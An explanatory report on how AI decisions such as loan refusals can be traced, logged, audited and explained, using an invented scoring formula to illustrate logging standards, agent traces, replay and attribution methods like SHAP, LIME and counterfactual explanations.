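# Explaining AI decisions: what must be traceable, what the law requires, and what to tell technical staff and the people affected

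## What does it mean to explain an AI decision?

Explaining an AI decision means giving someone information about why an AI system, together with the people and rules around it, arrived at a particular result. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, employers use them to rank job applicants, and hospitals use them to advise doctors. The research field that studies explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It dates back to programs such as MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections. MYCIN could list which of its rules had contributed to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. Most current systems learn from data instead of using hand-written rules. The terms "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" have also become muddled. Their meanings overlap, but an organisation can provide a lot of one without providing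 the one a person asked for.

### A refused loan

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant with one line of arithmetic:

score = 650 + (months in current job) − 40 × (missed payments) − 1.5 × (percentage points of card limit used)

The pass mark is 550. One applicant has been in their current job for 10 months, has missed 2 payments, and has used 90% of their card limit.

| | Applicant's value | Points |
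|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 650 |
| Months in current job | 10 | +10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −80 |
| Card limit used | 90% | −135 |
| **Score** | | **445** |

The score is 105 points short, and the lender refuses the loan.

The formula is the *model*, a procedure that turns information about a case into an output. Each piece of information the model uses is an *input factor*, and this model has three. Its output is a *score*, a number that places the applicant on a scale. The pass mark is a *threshold*, the value that separates a yes from a no. The multipliers in the formula (1, 40 and 1.5) are *weights*. An analyst could choose them by judgement, but in machine learning a computer fits them to past cases, which for a lender would be old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them.

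The threshold is outside the model. Someone at the lender set it at 550, and at 440 the same score would have got the applicant the loan. An explanation that covers only the model therefore leaves out one cause of the refusal. The *decision path* is the whole sequence from the input data through the model, the threshold and any human steps to the final decision. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, make the same point about an AI recruitment tool that they assessed for a municipality. A rejected candidate who asks why is asking about the whole process, which includes acceptance criteria and competing candidates as well as the algorithm.

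### Disclosure, transparency, trace and explanation

The least that a lender can tell the applicant is that it uses AI, which is called *disclosure*. A line on the application form such as "We use automated scoring" is true for every applicant, so it does not explain the 445.

*Transparency about a system* goes further but is still general. It covers matters such as which input factors the model uses, what data it was trained on, how often it errs and which uses to avoid. Developers often put this into a model card, a short standard document that accompanies a model. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared such cards with ethical requirements for AI and found that basic facts about a model's purpose and limits were the most common kind of transparency. None of the cards covered how to explain the model's predictions. Even an excellent card could not explain this refusal, because the developer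 wrote it before the applicant applied. If the lender published its entire formula, the applicant could redo the calculation, but only with the right inputs. The formula would not reveal a mistake in the lender's file, such as a second missed payment that never happened.

A *trace* is a record from which someone can later reconstruct the decision path of one case. For the loan, it would hold the values 10, 2 and 90 as the system read them, the version of the formula, the score, the threshold in force that day and the name of any employee who confirmed the result. Some of this comes from *logs*, the timestamped records of events that a system makes automatically while it runs. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose scheme Brännström and colleagues summarise, makes a related distinction between knowing what an algorithm does as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened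 when the program ran on one occasion. A programmer who knows every line of the code may not know what happened in a particular run.

An *explanation* is what someone makes from such material for a particular listener. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how people explain things to one another, Miller (2017) distinguishes this from causal attribution, which is extracting a chain of causes and displaying it. A specialist may be able to build an explanation from the chain, but Miller thinks it unreasonable to expect this of a layperson, however well the display is designed. For the loan applicant, an explanation might be one sentence about heavy card use and two missed payments.

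Miller also distinguishes explanation from *justification*, which gives reasons to think a decision is good but doesn't necessarily describe how it was made. For example, a lender can justify its policy by saying that borrowers with low scores default more often, but that doesn't tell an applicant why their score was low.

The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, part of a set of intergovernmental AI principles, also distinguishes telling people that AI is in use from helping them understand how a system is built and operates. The OECD uses "explainability" to mean enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about, so that they can challenge it. The principle does not generally call for releasing source code or datasets, which may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome.

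The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" are used inconsistently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper by Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues from the Vector Institute in Toronto, reverses the terms, using "interpretability" for how a model works inside and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. Miller treats the two words as synonyms. A promise of "explainable AI" in a contract or brochure therefore means very little until somebody asks which questions the system's owner will be able to answer, and about which cases.

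### Why a large neural network has no list of rules

The lender's formula is what Ramachandram and colleagues call a glass-box model, meaning that anyone who can read it can follow it. A neural network also consists of arithmetic, but far more of it. The input goes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights. Engineers can print every weight and intermediate result and still find no line that corresponds to "refuse anyone with more than two missed payments".

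One reason is that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the training procedure, the procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and no one puts the resulting regularities into words. The other reason is that the units do not match human concepts one to one. A single concept is spread over many units, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) identifies this as a main reason why looking inside a language model often yields no usable explanation.

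Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the mechanisms inside a trained network. They have succeeded with some narrow behaviours. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites "induction heads", components that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it, and the set of components that one language model uses to identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. On this evidence, networks contain structure that people can sometimes recover, but it is unclear whether they can do so for everything a large model does. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that much of a network's computation has no short description that humans could understand.

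Nobody has settled that question. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, a leading group, once aimed mainly for a full understanding of network mechanisms but has moved substantially towards work that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Anyone who has to explain a large network's decision today therefore relies largely on indirect methods. Some produce *attributions*, which are numbers showing how much each input factor moved the output. Others produce *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

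Opacity also depends partly on which model developers choose. Ramachandram and colleagues advise data scientists to prefer a readable model wherever it performs well enough, because an explanation added afterwards is a less reliable guide to what the model did.

### Who is asking, and why

The law assigns duties by role, and so does most of the research. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "provider", which this report calls the *developer*, as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If the lender bought its scoring software, the software company is the developer and the lender is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both. Brännström and colleagues observe that the line between developer and deployer is often blurred in practice,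 because customers adapt systems after delivery, and people on one side have to read documentation that people on the other side wrote for their own purposes.

Within these organisations, *technical staff* are the engineers, data scientists and internal auditors who build, test, monitor or repair the system. A *professional user*, such as a loan officer or a doctor, acts on the output but did not build the system. The *affected person* is the one the decision is about, here the loan applicant. Professional users and affected persons are both end users, though many authors use that term for only one of the two groups. External auditors and regulators are outside these organisations. The regulators include the national market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules in the EU.

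People want explanations of an AI decision for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. In lending, a data scientist who suspects a fault needs intermediate values, version numbers and a batch of similar cases for comparison in order to repair it. A loan officer wants to know how far to rely on the score. Ramachandram and colleagues describe an officer who must decide whether to follow, modify or override a recommendation, and they warn against both automatic trust and automatic distrust. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what the lender's file contains and which parts of it affected the decision. A regulator who wants to hold the lender to account may need to know whether it treats comparable applicants alike, which no explanation of a single case can show.

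The legal scholar Margot Kaminski ties this to rights. People can't use a right to have errors corrected unless they can see the errors, or a right against discrimination unless they can see which factors the system used. Brännström and colleagues build on this argument and define a system as transparent to someone to the degree that it can answer that person's legitimate questions. The same recruitment tool may therefore be transparent to an auditor and opaque to a candidate. They deliberately leave aside whether the person would understand the answer, since an answer has to exist before anyone can phrase it well.

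Current practice serves some of these groups better than others. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Of the builders, 53% said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, as did 49% of the policymakers but only 28% of the end users. The three groups largely agreed on what transparency was for, and all put accuracy and privacy at the centre. Participants came partly from an online panel and partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The end users had also chosen to use tools such as chatbots, so the survey did not measure how well current practice serves people such as loan applicants, who may never see the system that scores them.

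### What people count as an explanation

Miller's review of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science is best known for concluding that everyday explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else they expected. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the expected one the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but the right answer depends on it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but a poor answer to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

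The loan applicant's question "Why did you refuse me?" can mean at least three things. If the applicant means "rather than approve me", the answer is whatever kept the score under 550. If the applicant is comparing themselves with a colleague who got a loan, the answer is in the differences between their two files. If the same lender said yes last year, the answer is whatever has changed since, which could equally be the applicant's card balance or the lender's threshold.

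People also expect a *selection* of causes. They rarely want the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a great many. A contrast makes this easier. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" instead of "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the eyes, wings and stinger. Miller finds that a statistical generalisation about similar cases tends to leave people unsatisfied unless it comes with a cause. Explanation is also a *social* exchange in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes and can expect a further question.

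Most of this evidence comes from people explaining ordinary events and behaviour to each other, so it is a starting point for designing a lender's letter but doesn't prove that a given letter works. It also applies better to some people who ask for explanations than to others. Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who deny that every why-question has a hidden foil and argue that some questions call for the unbroken chain of causes. An auditor reconstructing a disputed case is plausibly asking for that chain, so two well-chosen reasons would be too few.

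Selection also lets the explainer mislead. Miller notes that the explainer and the recipient may have different goals, and that an explainer who mainly wants to win trust could do better with a convincing reason than with the true one. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches how the system actually produced its output. Many refused applicants would find "Your income is too low" believable, but it would not be faithful, because the invented lender's formula does not contain income.

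## What does it take to trace a decision step by step?

People use "tracing a decision" to mean two jobs. An auditor reconstructs what the whole system did in one case: which data came in, which version of the model ran, which threshold applied and what people did with the result. An interpretability researcher follows the computation inside the model. With the invented lender's formula, the two jobs barely differ, because anyone can redo the sum by hand. With a large neural network, a bank can have a complete record of a case without any readable account of what the network did between input and output. The record is still useful because many errors, such as a stale credit report or an out-of-date threshold, happen outside the model.

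### A record of the refused loan

Reconstructing a case starts with its log entries. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard on logging for AI systems, lists the usual parts of an entry: the time, the component or person it came from, the type of event, the data itself and sometimes a level of urgency. People as well as machines can create entries, so an employee's override belongs in the log too. The draft also requires logging functions to let people connect related entries when this is needed to manage risk. The simplest way to do this is to put the same case number on every entry for a case.

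For the applicant who scored 445, the entries might look like this:

| Step | Time (14 September 2026) | Log for case 20817 |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the applicant | 10:02:11 | Application form: current job began on 3 November 2025 |
| Input from outside | 10:02:14 | Credit bureau report, figures as of 31 August: 2 missed payments, card balance 4,500, card limit 5,000 |
| Data preparation | 10:02:15 | Preparation code, version 1.8: 10 complete months in job; 4,500 ÷ 5,000 = 90% of limit used |
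| Model | 10:02:15 | Scoring formula, version 3.2 |
| Raw output | 10:02:15 | 445 |
| Rule | 10:02:16 | Lending policy, version 12, in force since 1 September: refuse below 550. Result: refuse |
| Human review | 14:31 to 14:32 | Loan officer 118 opened the case, saw the score and result, and confirmed the refusal |
| Message | 14:40 | Refusal letter, template version 5, full text stored, sent by email |

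The preparation code calculated the 90% figure, which is not in the credit report, so a bug in that code would produce a wrong score from correct data. The report also has two dates, the day its figures apply to and the moment the lender fetched it. If the applicant paid off the card on 5 September, these dates let an auditor see that the lender used the older balance. The version numbers help only if the lender keeps the old versions, because an auditor can't check a score against version 3.2 of the formula if somebody has overwritten it.

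An auditor can use this record to check the arithmetic, confirm which pass mark was in force and test a correction. For example, if one of the missed payments never happened, removing it raises the score to 485. That is still below the pass mark of 550, so the mistake did not change the decision.

Other questions need different evidence. The auditor can see that 445 fell below 550, but not why a missed payment deducts 40 points instead of 20, or why the lender chose 550. The credit bureau's report may be false. The officer confirmed the refusal within about a minute, which suggests a cursory review but doesn't prove one. To find out whether the lender treats similar applicants alike, the auditor would have to compare many of these records.

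### Who chose the weights, and who approved them

Events that took place before the applicant applied explain the 40 points. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording such events in an *audit trail*, a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical changes to the people who authorised them. It covers the data behind a model, the tests that justified its release, and any approvals or waivers, with the reasons for each. If an organisation adapts a language model without retraining it, by rewriting its instructions or changing the documents it can search, those instructions and documents also need version numbers and a named author.

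The lender's audit trail would contain the old loans an analyst used to fit the weights, the test results for version 3.2, and the name of whoever approved the pass mark. These records document where the number 40 came from, but whether it is a good number is a statistical question.

Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a fictional bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version of the model served the customer, which prompt template and settings were active, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and who had approved the release. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. In a second example, where software drafts doctors' notes, investigators also need to know how often clinicians accepted a draft with minimal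 edits, which is much better evidence about human review than a box marked "confirmed".

The proposal comes with an open-source software library, but the argument for it rests on a proof of concept and invented scenarios, not on a trial in a working bank. The company that trained the model, the company that adapted it and the deployer each hold part of the trail, so software alone won't be enough. They would also have to agree on shared identifiers and on who may see what.

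### The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970

ISO/IEC 24970 is meant to give AI logs a common form. The CEN text of the draft groups the triggers for a log entry into normal operation (a user request or a software error), automated monitoring (a sign that incoming data no longer resemble the training data) and human oversight. Organisations have to choose which events to log according to risk, rather than follow one list for every system. In the technical documentation, they must justify that choice, the precision of their timestamps and any limits they set for privacy.

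The ISO/IEC standard for AI system logging was still unpublished in early December 2026, so a supplier that advertises compliance today is claiming compliance with a draft. National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and by June it had reached the final-draft stage (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). The repository entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still describes a final draft. The German standards body, DIN, lists it as a project in *Artificial intelligence*, under the planned designation ISO/IEC 24970:2026.

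A European companion, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026. It relies on the international text and adapts it to the logging duty in the EU AI Act. For that purpose, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account is sufficient if it lets an authority or the developer verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Because this tests the system rather than the individual case, a lender's logs could plausibly pass without containing the officer's confirmation or the letter that the applicant received.

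### When an agent handles the application

An AI *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as searching files or running other software, and choose its next step based on the results. Suppose the lender hands its applications to a coordinating agent. The agent looks up the lending policy, uses a second agent to find the job start date on a payslip, runs the scoring formula and drafts the letter. Nobody has fixed the order of these steps in advance, and the text of any document the agents read can affect what happens next.

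Engineers usually record such a run as a set of nested *spans*. A span is the record of one operation. It has a name, a start and end time, an identifier of its own, and the identifier of the operation that started it. From those identifiers, software can rebuild the run as a tree:

```
invoke_agent: loan coordinator
    chat: decide what to do first
    retrieval: lending policy, version 12
    invoke_agent: payslip reader
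        execute_tool: read the scanned payslip
        chat: find the job start date
    execute_tool: scoring formula, version 3.2
    chat: draft the refusal letter
```

The operation names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared vocabulary from an open-source project for monitoring software. The conventions provide identifiers for the agent, its version, the conversation, the data source and each model response. They have separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that answered, because an intermediary may pass a request on to a different company's model. The monitoring company Honeycomb advises that when one agent calls another, the calling agent should record the call and the called agent should record its own steps under its own name. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the coordinator or the payslip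 reader made a mistake.

The conventions do not record the content of prompts and answers by default. An organisation has to switch that on, and the documentation warns that these fields are likely to contain personal data. A lender that keeps the default settings will know that the payslip reader ran for four seconds, but not what the payslip contained or what date the agent extracted. The lender can use that record to investigate a slow system, but not to reconstruct a decision. The vocabulary may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked it as in development, and had made no official release by 21 August.

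Even with the content switched on, a tree of spans shows the order of events but not how they influenced one another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agent records, lists what the record of a tool call should contain: the tool, its input format, the values the agent passed, the result, and the later steps that used the result. The last item matters most when an early step goes wrong. If the payslip reader misreads the year 2025 as 2015, the applicant appears to have 130 months in the job, the score becomes 565, and the lender approves the loan. An auditor who can trace the date from the payslip to the score will find the cause quickly.

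*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) argues for building such links into the system while it runs, so it can work out which later results a correction invalidates. In the example, correcting the date would invalidate the score and the letter but not the policy lookup.

### Why a second run may give a different answer

One way to check a record is to run the system again. This works for the lender's formula if the lender has kept the inputs and version 3.2. It often fails for a language model. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software should always pick the most likely option.

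Models that companies run on shared servers can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. The number of requests a server processes together affects how it carries out the calculations. Differences in hardware have a similar effect, according to *AgentReplay* (2026), and a tiny numerical difference can flip the choice between two nearly equal options, after which the model continues from different text. A fixed *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes a repeat more likely but does not guarantee it on a shared service. *Causal Agent Replay* found that a model running locally,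 with one request at a time and a fixed seed, reproduces its output exactly.

The models and services an agent relies on can also change. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, points out that companies change the models behind their services without notice. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that repeating identical actions with an agent called OpenClaw under fixed conditions did not produce identical traces. Besides random sampling, the traces differed because the agent assembled slightly different background material each time and outside services gave different responses. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts stayed the same from run to run, but what the model wrote varied, including its notes to itself and its choice of tools.

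An organisation can trace a decision even if it can't repeat it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that traceability requires information that explains how each accepted result came from the state before it and why the system or a person accepted it, but not an exact rerun of the model. In practice, this means storing the model's answer at the time, because it may be impossible to reproduce later.

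### What happens when researchers replay recorded runs

Replaying a recording avoids much of this variation. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent at every point where it receives unpredictable input, such as a model's answer or a tool's result. During a replay, the program gets the stored answers instead of fresh ones. Engineers can also replay only some of these points and let new code run at the others. For example, the lender could keep the recorded payslip and model answers from a faulty approval and test whether a new date check would have stopped it.

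Chawla and Koul tried this on six recorded failures. Recording added 23 microseconds at each point, or 0.008% of the time they assumed for a model call, and 20 full replays gave identical results. In all six cases, their tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. But the model calls were simulated, and six failures are too few to show how well the method would work on a bank's live systems.

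A record that seems complete can also leave out something important. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agents' recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of 147, without calling a model. The runs came from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for testing agents. A replay passed only if its printed output, database changes and final test result all matched the original in two separate attempts. With the documented settings restored, 42 of the 71 passed. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 passed. The whole difference came from runs in which the agent made at least two login requests.

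Much of the gap was superficial. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed under the documented settings, the printed text differed only because of the expiry time of a login token, a temporary pass that keeps a user signed in. When Liu and Lu let those 25 runs finish, 24 reached the same end state as the original. The other four failed runs produced the right text and test result but left different data in the database.

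One run passed every check under both procedures, yet the two replays still differed. When Liu and Lu had both replays log out and then try the first login token again, the token worked in one and failed in the other. The replays had issued different tokens, and the list of cancelled tokens was outside the database that the checks compared. The experiment covers one old simulated environment, and a 12-case pilot on another benchmark found no such discrepancies, so the pass rates are weak evidence about other systems. But the experiment does show that a replay can reach the right result without restoring everything that could affect the next step.

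### Cost, privacy, tampering and unreadable logs

Recording everything has drawbacks. The CEN draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. It also says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Eight entries for a loan add little load, but an agent that reads long documents and calls many tools can produce far more. This is one reason OpenTelemetry advises against recording full tool definitions by default.

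The most useful entries are often the most sensitive. The loan record contains a person's debts and employment, and an agent's record might contain a whole payslip. Removing all identifying details protects the applicant's privacy, but then no one can find the case if the applicant complains. As a compromise, a lender can put only the case number in the trace and store names separately, with tighter access.

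Deleting records early also protects privacy, but some mistakes take a long time to discover. An applicant may not learn that a payment was wrongly recorded as missed until another lender refuses them a year later. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft European standard, CEN's prEN 18229-1, requires its logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

*NovaFabric* states, "A log anyone can edit is not evidence." If an employee changes the pass mark in the record from 550 to 440 after a complaint, the altered entry looks as genuine as the original. A common protection is to calculate a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, and include it in the next entry. Changing one entry then breaks the match with every entry after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the organisation needs to keep a copy of the latest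 one somewhere that person cannot reach. This method detects later changes but not entries that were false from the start.

A log can also be complete and genuine but practically unreadable. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, call a stored answer a resource that people still need a usable way to connect with what they know. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, found that existing monitoring tools show an agent's actions but leave the reviewer to work out which ones matter for a particular conclusion. Their system arranges the record in layers and links each claim to its evidence. A reviewer of the loan could start from "10 months in current job" and go straight to the payslip, without reading the rest of the run. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the system on data analysis and coding tasks, where the reviewers are likely to be specialists. A loan applicant who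 received the same kind of layered record would probably still need someone to explain it.

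## How are the reasons for a single decision calculated?

A complete trace shows that the invented lender's formula turned 10 months in the job, two missed payments and 90% card use into a score of 445, but it does not rank those three facts by importance. To rank them, an analyst has to choose a calculation method, and reasonable methods can give different main reasons even for a formula this simple.

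### Models that anyone can read

The lender's formula is a simple *scorecard*, a model that adds up points for each input factor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how analysts build a conventional scorecard. They divide each factor into categories, such as card use between 80% and 90%, and give each category a value based on how common it is among borrowers who defaulted compared with those who repaid. They then use fitted weights to convert these values into points. Anyone with the table of points can check a score by hand.

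A short *decision tree* is just as easy to read. It is a series of yes-or-no questions whose answers lead to an outcome. In a lender's tree, the first question might be whether card use is above 75%, and the second whether the applicant has missed more than one payment. If both answers are yes, the application is refused. The explanation for a refused applicant is their path through the tree, for example card use of 90% and two missed payments.

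The size of a reason, and whether it counts for or against an applicant, depends on the *baseline*, the reference case that the analyst compares the applicant with. On the scorecard, the applicant gets −135 points for card use, −80 for missed payments and +10 for time in the job. Using these points as the reasons makes the baseline someone who started work today, has never missed a payment and has an unused card. The lender's average applicant has been in their job for 50 months, so it would be odd to tell someone with 10 months that their job history helped them.

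### Shapley values

For models that nobody can read, the most common attributions are *Shapley values*, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a set of methods based on this idea. In SHAP, the players are the input factors, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this applicant and the baseline output.

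The calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant, so the best guess is the average output. The analyst then reveals one factor at a time and notes how far the output moves. Because the movement can depend on the order, the analyst averages over every possible order. As a formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the attribution of factor i, and n is the number of factors.
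- S is a set of factors that the analyst has already revealed. It doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of factors in it.
- v(S) is the model's expected output when the analyst knows only the factors in S. The second bracket is therefore the change from revealing i next.
- The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.
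- Σ means adding up the results for every possible S.

Three factors can be ordered in six ways. Factor i comes first in two of these orders, last in two, and second in two, once after each of the other factors.

For a linear model with statistically independent factors, the order makes no difference. Revealing a factor replaces its average value with the applicant's value, and the output moves by the same amount whatever else the analyst knows. The fractions add up to 1, so the whole formula reduces to:

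attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

The lender's average applicant has 50 months in the job, 0.5 missed payments, 40% card use and a score of 620. The attributions are −1.5 × (90 − 40) = −75 for card use, −40 × (2 − 0.5) = −60 for missed payments and 1 × (10 − 50) = −40 for time in the job. They add up to −175, the difference between this applicant's score of 445 and the average applicant's 620.

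Independence matters because learning one of two related factors changes what an analyst expects the other to be. Suppose applicants with two missed payments use 70% of their card limit on average. An analyst who learns about the missed payments first would also expect higher card use, and would lower the expected score by 105 points instead of 60. Learning the actual card use would then lower it by only 30. Some SHAP software adjusts for this relationship and some replaces each factor separately, so two analysts can report different Shapley values for the same score. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this disagreement can occur even for a factor that enters the model as a simple linear term.

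Averaging over orders can also understate factors that matter only in combination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in log-odds, a scale on which a rise in the chance of default from 10% to 20% is about 0.8 units. A short credit history and heavy card use add 4 units of risk, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign credit history and card use 2 units each, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would remove all 4 units. If the card figure were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

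Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions with three properties: they add up to the output, they are zero for absent factors, and a factor's attribution never falls when its effect in the model grows. This holds only after the analyst has decided what "absent" means. The computation needed for exact values grows quickly with the number of factors. Three factors have 8 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

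### LIME

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes LIME as fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. The software creates many variations of the case and runs the complex model on them. It then fits a small linear formula to the results, counting the closest variations more heavily, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

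Applying this procedure directly to the lender's three numbers would recover the weights 1, −40 and −1.5 for every applicant. These weights show how sensitive the score is to each factor, not how much each factor contributed to the 175-point gap. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME usually weights the variations by rules of thumb, and that one particular weighting makes the same procedure produce Shapley values.

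### How the baseline changes the main reason

The lender could also reasonably use people who only just passed as the baseline for the refused applicant, instead of the average applicant. At this lender, those people have 70 months in the job, 1.5 missed payments, 70% card use and a score of 555.

| | Starting score | Average applicant | Applicants just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 650 | 620 | 555 |
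| Months in current job | +10 | −40 | **−60** |
| Missed payments | −80 | −60 | −20 |
| Card limit used | **−135** | **−75** | −30 |
| Total difference | −205 | −175 | −110 |

The main reason changes from card use to time in the job when the applicant is compared with people who barely passed instead of with the average applicant. People who barely passed also tend to have missed payments and heavy card use, but they have been in their jobs for much longer. Every column is correct. The comparison with the average applicant shows how this applicant differs from everyone who applies, while the comparison with people who barely passed shows what separates this applicant from those who got a loan.

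Sudjianto and Burakov measured this effect in simulated credit data, using a model made of many small decision trees. They compared each of 400 refused applicants in five simulated datasets with 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they chose the 50 for their similarity to the applicant instead of at random, the main reason changed for 32% of applicants. The main reason changed for only about 7% when they kept the comparison group fixed and removed the model's errors by replacing it with the true risk formula behind the simulation.

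One applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's paper had a seriously overdue account and used 53% of their card limit. The random near-passing group also used 53% on average, so card use explained almost none of the gap and late payments explained all of it. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but the group used only 27% of their limits, so card use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

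US credit rules allow lenders to compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who narrowly passed. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline near the pass mark, because a refusal letter explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. Miller found the same contrast in everyday explanations. By this standard, a baseline of excellent applicants is a poor choice. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a proposal from researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, allows several baselines but illustrates the method with a favourable profile, well above the average on each factor.

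The trace should include whichever baseline the lender chooses. Without it, an auditor can't reproduce the −75 or tell whether the lender changed its comparison group between two applicants. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) attribute many disagreements between explanation methods to unstated choices of this kind and propose a checklist for reporting those choices.

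### Searching for the nearest successful application

An attribution of −75 for card use does not tell the applicant how far to reduce it. A counterfactual explanation does. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. They find such statements by searching for the input closest to the person's own that produces the desired output. The search looks for the alternative input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

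λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is the alternative data, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The squared term penalizes missing that target. The software increases the multiplier λ until the model's output is close enough to the target. The last term, d, measures the distance between the real and alternative data.

The loan applicant needs 105 more points to reach the pass mark of 550. Cutting card use from 90% to 20% would add exactly that (1.5 × 70 = 105). Clearing both missed payments would add only 80 points, for a score of 525. Reaching 550 through time in the job alone would take another 105 months, or almost nine years.

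The "nearest" of these changes depends on how the lender measures distance, since months, payments and percentages have different units. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. Suppose the typical variation is 24 months, one missed payment and 20 percentage points. Cutting card use to 20% has a distance of 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5. Removing both missed payments and cutting card use to about 73% has a distance of 2.8, so the search would return that instead. But the applicant can't undo payments they really missed, so the nearest change would be useless as advice.

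Wachter and colleagues ran into similar problems with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a simple distance measure, the search produced fractional values for race. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, some of the resulting grade averages were impossible, including 8.4 and −1.6. Scaling each factor by its usual variation fixed the grades. The corrected search changed the race of every black student in the examples to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to reach a different result.

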